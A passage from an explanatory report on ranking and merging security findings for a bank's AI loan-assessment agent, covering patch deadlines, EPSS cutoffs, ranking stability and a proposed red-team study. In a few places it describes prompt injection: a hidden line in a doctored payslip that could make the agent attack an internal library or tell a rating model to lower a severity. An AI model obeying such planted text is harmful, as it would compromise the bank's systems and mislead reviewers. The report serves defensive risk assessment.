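| Model | The provider replaces the model | The tests for A and the quality of credit assessments |
| Tool or permission | The agent gets a tool that fetches web pages | Who can now reach C |
| Exploitation | CISA adds C to its catalog | C's deadline |
| Framework | OWASP publishes a new list | Ranks that relied on the old list, and any new entries |
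| Law | The EU moves a date again | The latest start dates for D, E and F |

A small change, such as giving the agent a tool that sends web requests, can matter. The library accepts connections only from the internal network, but the agent is on that network. With the tool, a hidden line in a payslip might make the agent attack the library from the inside.

If the bank then counted C as publicly exposed, C's deadline in CERT/CC's table for the CISA directive would change from the next major upgrade to 14 days, even though the flaw itself was the same. If attackers could automate the attack, the same change would cut the deadline from 60 days to three.

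FedRAMP recommends automatic checks on representative samples of anything new or significantly changed. It also requires providers to treat a failure in their own process for finding flaws as a vulnerability. This is a good rule for the bank, because a broken scanner produces the same empty report as a working one does on a system with no flaws.

Some inputs change too often to justify a new ranking each time. EPSS scores, for example, can change every day. If the bank had 200 findings with EPSS scores, and each score had a 1% chance of crossing a cutoff on any given day, the bank would get about two alerts a day, or 730 a year. Many of them would be for scores moving back and forth across the cutoff.

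Two cutoffs would work better. For example, the bank could review a finding when its score rises above 0.10 and lower its priority again only after the score has stayed below 0.05 for 30 days. The bank should also record the EPSS version, because a jump on the day a new version comes out may reflect the new model rather than a change in attacker activity.

A flat score doesn't justify closing a finding, because most flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog had no high score before CISA listed them. A rising score is still a reason to look at a finding.

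### The case against keeping everything

One objection is that reviewing old findings leaves staff less time to fix them. NIST's experience with its vulnerability database supports this. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, so NIST chose to do less work on most flaws.

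US policy on fixing flaws has moved the same way. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the June directive would let agencies "defer patching lower priority vulnerabilities". Agencies must start following its timelines on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP moved the start of its own rules for cloud providers from June 2027 to the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

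AI was one reason for the policy change. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack on the flaw it fixes. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA also cited AI's effect on the number of flaws that people find.

It is harder to tell how much AI has added to the volume. NIST didn't mention AI when it explained its April change. Submissions grew 263% over five years, an average of about 29% a year, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. That is only slightly faster than the average, so the figures show no sudden jump by March. AI could still account for part of the growth, and later months may look different.

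The objection is much stronger against constant reviews than against keeping records. Keeping 400 low-ranked findings in a database takes almost no effort. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, or 267 hours a year if the bank does it every quarter.

NIST suggests an annual review, in which an organisation archives risks that no longer matter and checks the archive for any that have returned. FedRAMP advises that agencies generally need to review an accepted flaw only when it is added or when they reassess the risk because their use of the service has changed. The bank could do both, reviewing findings when something changes and the whole list once a year.

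FedRAMP also recommends that agencies normally ignore overdue and accepted flaws with an impact rating of 2 or less. Providers should still deal with flaws rated 2 within set times, up to 192 days for those that attackers are unlikely to exploit, but the agency may never review the overdue ones.

Checking a small random sample would give the bank some protection against this. If 5% of its low-ranked findings are in the wrong place, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Checking 20 findings a quarter, at ten minutes each, would take three hours and 20 minutes.

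### The records for C and F

With only two days of development approved, the bank's records for C and F might look like this:

| | C: library flaw | F: no override procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Open, waiting for the next upgrade | Open, work to start by 9 September 2027 |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure | Head of lending |
| Next review | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
| Move up if | Outsiders can reach the library, or attackers start using the flaw | Loan officers find that the bank has refused suitable applicants |
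| Close when | A scan finds the corrected version on every server | Loan officers have overridden the agent and reversed its changes in a test |

C gets a human review because the vulnerability-based team put it first. The reviewer confirms that only internal machines can reach the library and that there is no known exploitation. Waiting for the upgrade also assumes that attackers can't automate the attack. FedRAMP requires providers to assume they can, unless evidence shows otherwise. If the bank did the same, C would have a 60-day deadline. Installing the patch takes only one day, which may soon be less work than continuing to check whether C can wait.

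Finding F gets a review because it ties for first on the legal list. It is also the finding most likely to fall below a minimum exposure, since applicants bear nearly all the harm. Loan officers should therefore recheck a sample of refusals before anyone accepts the delay. If they find wrongly refused applicants, work on F should start at once. Otherwise, the head of lending can accept the risk of waiting until September, but can't waive the legal duty that follows in December.

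## How can anyone tell whether the merged ranking is a good one?

A ranking can be repeatable and stable without reflecting how dangerous the findings are. If the invented bank ranked its six findings by their letter labels, A to F, anyone who repeated the exercise would get the same order, and changing a rating or a weight would not affect it.

A merged ranking needs three separate tests. It is reproducible if other people who follow the same rules get the same order, and stable if small changes to the inputs barely change that order. It is predictive if the findings near the top lead to more harm than those near the bottom. Merging is worthwhile only if the merged ranking predicts harm better than a single framework's list. Passing the first two tests can't make up for failing the third, because even an alphabetical list would pass the first two.

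### Getting the same order twice

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, replace much of an assessor's judgement with fixed rules. The assessor looks at named files in a project and scores each safeguard from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). MITRE ATLAS lists mitigations against each attack technique, and the method links each mitigation to two groups of safeguards. The mandatory ones must all be in place, while the compensating ones can substitute for each other. The strength of mitigation $m$ is

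$$\mu_m = \min\left(\min_{c \in A_m} s_c,\ \max_{c \in B_m} s_c\right)$$

where $s_c$ is the score of safeguard $c$, $A_m$ is the mandatory group and $B_m$ the compensating group. If the mandatory safeguards score 3 and 1 and the compensating ones 2 and 0, the strength is 1.

Each technique then gets a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 means easiest for the attacker. A technique gets a 3 if any of its core mitigations has a strength of 0. It gets a 0 only if all its core mitigations have a strength of 3 and all its optional ones at least 2.

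Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches all possible inputs for a counterexample, to verify four properties of these rules:

- Every result stays on the scale from 0 to 3.
- Every set of scores produces a result.
- The rules apply in the intended order.
- A stronger safeguard never makes an attack more feasible.

The solver ran 302 searches, covering 32 mitigations and 54 techniques, and found no counterexample. This proves that the properties hold for every possible combination of scores. Any scoring formula should have the last property, because without it a team could improve its results by weakening a safeguard.

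The proof covers the rules but not their inputs. People still score the safeguards, link them to mitigations, decide which mitigations are core, and rate each attack's impact. When Huang and colleagues ran tests on five public software projects, they gave every technique the same impact because they couldn't know how users had deployed each project. They also stress that feasibility levels don't forecast attacks.

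Two assessors used the same files to score 15 safeguards in each of two of the projects, and agreed exactly in 18 of 30 cases. All but one of the 12 disagreements were by a single level, so Huang and colleagues expect them to have little effect on the results. The effect may be larger than they expect, because in seven of the disagreements one assessor scored the safeguard 0 and the other didn't, and a single 0 can be enough to give a technique the highest feasibility level.

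The links between mitigations and safeguards matter even more. When Huang and colleagues treated every linked safeguard as mandatory, all 54 techniques got the highest level in all five projects, and simulated improvements to up to eight safeguards per project didn't change those levels. This version of the method is as reproducible as the others, but it can't rank the techniques.

The bank can test its merged ranking by asking someone who hasn't seen it to rebuild it from the 14 original entries and the written rules. If the two rankings differ, the rules leave a choice open, and the bank can find out which one.

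### Measuring how far the order moves

Kendall's tau measures how similar two orders are. With $n$ findings, it is

$$\tau = \frac{S - R}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $S$ is the number of pairs in the same order on both lists and $R$ is the number of reversed pairs. Tau has the same range as Spearman's correlation, from −1 to 1. In this simple version, a pair that is tied on either list counts towards neither $S$ nor $R$.

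The bank can use tau to see how much its ranking depends on each framework. The Borda count, with 0 points for absent findings, gave the order B, E, A, D, C, F. Leaving out one list at a time and counting again gives these results for the 15 pairs:

| List left out | New order | Pairs reversed | Pairs tied | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | B and D tied, E, F, C, A | 5 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Control-based | A, then B, C and E tied, then D and F tied | 3 | 4 | 0.33 |
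| Vulnerability-based | E, B, D, F, A, C | 4 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Regulatory | B, A, C, E, D, F | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |

This ranking is unstable. Finding A, an attack that works today, ranks first if the control-based list is left out and last if the threat-based list is left out. Because the lists have gaps, leaving one out can remove half of the evidence about a finding. The bank should therefore repeat the test once it has filled the gaps.

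Changing a weight is a gentler test. If the bank multiplies the threat-based team's points by a weight $w$, the order stays the same only while $w$ is between about 0.83 and 1.33. Below that range D overtakes A, and above it C overtakes D. Either change reverses one pair, which gives a tau of 0.87. But B stays first for any weight above 0 and below 5, so the bank can be fairly confident about B's first place even if it can't justify the exact weight.

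Tau treats a swap at the bottom of the list the same as a swap at the top. If the bank can afford only two fixes, it should also record how often each finding reaches the top two when the weights vary.

### Do rankings of AI harms survive noisy ratings?

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, ran tests like these on a ranking of nine kinds of harm from AI, such as physical, financial and political harm. The data were 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository, each recording who was harmed and how. Users of the method put nine groups of affected people in order of severity. In the published example, artists are at the bottom and the general public at the top. The score for each kind of harm works out as

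$$\frac{\text{average position of the groups affected} - 0.5}{9}$$

so political and economic harm, with 0.85, came first because it mostly affected groups near the top.

Vei and colleagues then swapped neighbouring groups at random, once, twice or five times. The resulting rankings of harms had rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 with each other. They also deleted annotations at random. Deleting up to 20% moved scores by only a few hundredths, and the harms at the top and bottom of the ranking kept their places even when 80% were deleted.

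These results are encouraging, but the changes were mild. Swapping two neighbouring groups can change a score by at most one ninth, and usually changes it by much less. When Vei and colleagues tried every possible order of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Its actual score of 0.85 is almost the maximum, so it ranks first largely because the general public was placed at the top. Small disagreements about severity don't change the ranking much, but very different views of whose harm matters most could change it a lot.

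Random deletion is also a milder test than real gaps in the data, because incidents that never reach a public database aren't missing at random. The results concern broad kinds of harm to society, so they don't show that a ranking of security findings would be as stable. The bank can still copy the method by swapping neighbouring places on each team's list and deleting one or two of the 14 entries at a time.

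### When an AI model adjusts the ratings

A language model can read far more evidence than a security team, but it may give a different ranking each time someone asks. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Sola Security that limits the model's role for this reason. The system ranks an organisation's machines, accounts, databases and other resources. The model reads each finding in context and may raise, lower or keep its severity label. For example, public access to a storage folder is harmless if the folder holds a website's pictures but serious if it holds customer records. The model also classifies how important each resource and its data are to the business. A fixed formula then calculates the final score.

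Engelberg and colleagues evaluated the model on a snapshot of one organisation's 131,625 resources, of which 39,304 had at least one sign of risk. They compared scores before and after the model's changes for resources with at least one changed label. With their baseline settings, the share in the lowest band, "info", rose from 0% to 53%, while the next band, "low", fell from 84% to 35% and "medium" fell from 16% to 12%. No resource ended up in the high or critical bands.

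The model therefore acted mainly as a filter for minor findings. This could save staff a lot of work or hide real problems where few people look. The evaluation can't show which happened, because nobody checked the downgrades against later attacks. Engelberg and colleagues acknowledge that without incident records, they can't claim that attackers are more likely to compromise the higher-scoring resources. They also didn't run the model repeatedly on the same findings, so how often its labels would change is unknown.

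The fixed formula still helps, because a reviewer can compare the old and new labels and see how each affects the score. If the bank used such a system, the model might reasonably lower C (the library flaw) because outsiders can't reach it. The bank should record the model's reason, and a person should still review C because one team ranked it first. The bank should also be careful with the evidence for A, because a model that reads the doctored payslip also reads its hidden line, and a similar line could contain an instruction to lower the rating.

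### Checking a ranking against later attacks

For ordinary software, researchers can test a ranking by fixing it on one date and checking which flaws attackers later use. *Ties at the Top*, by Gianluca Martinuz and Paolo Ceravolo, does this for flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025. It reconstructs each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and excludes flaws already in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. It then selects the top 5% by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS, which is 1,919 of 38,368 flaws in each case. A selection counts as a success if CISA adds the flaw to its catalog within the next 180 days.

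CISA added 40 of the flaws in that time. EPSS had picked 16 of them and CVSS five, while a random 5% would have included two on average. EPSS therefore ranked flaws better than the results from Koscinski and colleagues might suggest.

A tie-breaking rule based on publication date filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the CVSS selection, because the cutoff fell among 3,743 flaws that all scored 9.8, the same as C. With the luckiest choice among the tied flaws, CVSS would have caught nine. For flaws published in the first three months of 2026, CVSS caught four of 11 and EPSS three, but other ways of breaking the ties would have given CVSS anywhere from one to five. A single comparison over a short period can therefore make the worse method look better.

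The 2025 figures also allow a rough test of merging. The two top-5% lists together contain 3,570 different flaws, including 19 of the 40. The top 10% by EPSS alone contains 3,837 flaws, including 20 of the 40. Combining the lists worked about as well as going further down the better one. Other ways of merging might do better, but it makes sense to compare any merged ranking with the best single list at the same workload.

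Even this test depends on an incomplete record. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counted 1,513 flaws in CISA's catalog and 4,599 in one from the company VulnCheck that includes CISA's entries. A test that uses only CISA's catalog treats about two-thirds of the flaws in VulnCheck's as unexploited. The listing date can also be later than the first attack.

Only C among the bank's findings could be tested this way, because the others have no CVE IDs. Thousands of organisations may run the same library, so an attack on any of them is evidence about the flaw. For the other five, nobody publishes a list of agents that had the same weakness and came to no harm.

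### What AI incident databases can supply

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An assessor could use such a database to check whether a merged list omits a kind of problem that has already hurt people, or to find a realistic worst case for F (no override procedure).

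Incident counts are much less useful for ranking. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count mixes how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how often anyone reports the harm:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share reported}$$

The last factor can reverse a ranking. Suppose attackers alter records at 100 banks and 2% of the cases become public, while 20 chatbots insult customers and half of the cases become public. A database of public cases would contain two cases of altered records and ten of insults.

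The reporting is selective in several known ways. The main databases draw on news coverage, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the same incident can appear in more than one, so adding their counts inflates the total. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) lists a bias towards large, English-speaking companies. News coverage is particularly likely to miss security problems, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) points out that companies may fix a flaw quietly or never detect the attacker. The bias also changes over time. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may lose interest in incidents that have become routine, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the second effect is much larger.

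Mengesha and colleagues show that correcting for usage can reverse an apparent trend. They looked at US conversations in which people sought help from chatbots about self-harm. By their estimate, the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. The estimates are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. The researchers couldn't produce an estimate for cyberattacks with the same method, because attackers don't announce how often they try and failed attacks go unreported.

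Incidents are also hard to connect with the weaknesses behind them. Lambros and Wilson classified a second set of 46 incidents involving AI agents and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. Researchers can't use an incident to judge which ranking was right if they can't tell which weakness caused it.

Official incident reports could eventually help the bank check its ranking. The EU AI Act requires organisations to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to pool or publish the reports. A report useful to the bank would include the weaknesses known before the incident, their ratings at the time and the number of similar systems in use.

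### The study that would settle the matter

No published study seems to have compared merged rankings of AI security findings by what happened afterwards. A good one would start with many AI systems, each checked against the same four kinds of framework. The researchers would make several identical copies of each system and repair each copy according to a different ranking:

- the list from each single framework
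- a vote count
- a composite score
- a decision tree
- all the findings in random order.

Merging collects more findings and also puts them in order. Comparing the merged ranking with a random order of the same findings shows whether the ordering helps. If the merged ranking beats each framework on its own but does no better than the random order, the benefit comes from the extra findings and the ranking method adds nothing.

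Every copy would get the same amount of repair time, such as ten developer days, and developers' estimates of how long each fix would take would be the same for all copies. The researchers would publish the rankings, the tie-breaking rules and the measure of harm before anyone attacked the systems. Skilled testers would then attack the copies without knowing which ranking had guided the repairs. They would spend equal time on each copy and repeat each attack several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same attack. They could also use weaknesses that none of the frameworks had found.

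Testing only with attacks would undervalue some of the fixes. For D (no logs), the testers could change records and see whether staff can trace what happened. For F, the researchers could plant wrong credit assessments and count how many of them the loan officers correct. They would also have to decide in advance how to weigh a wrongly refused applicant against an altered record, since no experiment can settle that.

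Using copies avoids leaving real customers exposed to known weaknesses and keeps differences between systems from affecting the comparison. Later attacks on the real systems would be a more realistic measure, but there might be too few to compare the methods, and the organisations might not notice them all. The researchers could still record the attacks that are noticed over a year or two, to check whether the testers had concentrated on the same weaknesses as real attackers.

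The study would have to be fairly large. If each system received only one ranking, the number needed per ranking, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, would be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of systems that still suffer a serious attack under the two rankings being compared. If merging cut that share from 50% to 30%, the study would need about 90 systems per ranking. If it cut the share only to 40%, it would need about 384. Comparing copies of the same system should reduce these numbers, but comparing many rankings at once would raise them again.

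One bank could not do this alone, but a group of banks might with a regulator's help. Automated attack tools could make it cheaper. According to *FORGE* (2026), no automated system yet uses the results of exploitation attempts at scale to calibrate priority scores, even for ordinary software.

The bank could run a very small version now by sealing its merged ranking, having outside testers attack a copy of the agent, and seeing which findings they used. If the testers used two of the six findings and the ranking had put both on top, that would be only weak evidence that the ranking was good, because a random order would have a one in 15 chance of doing the same. The bank would learn more by sharing its sealed ranking and the testers' results with other banks that had run the same test.
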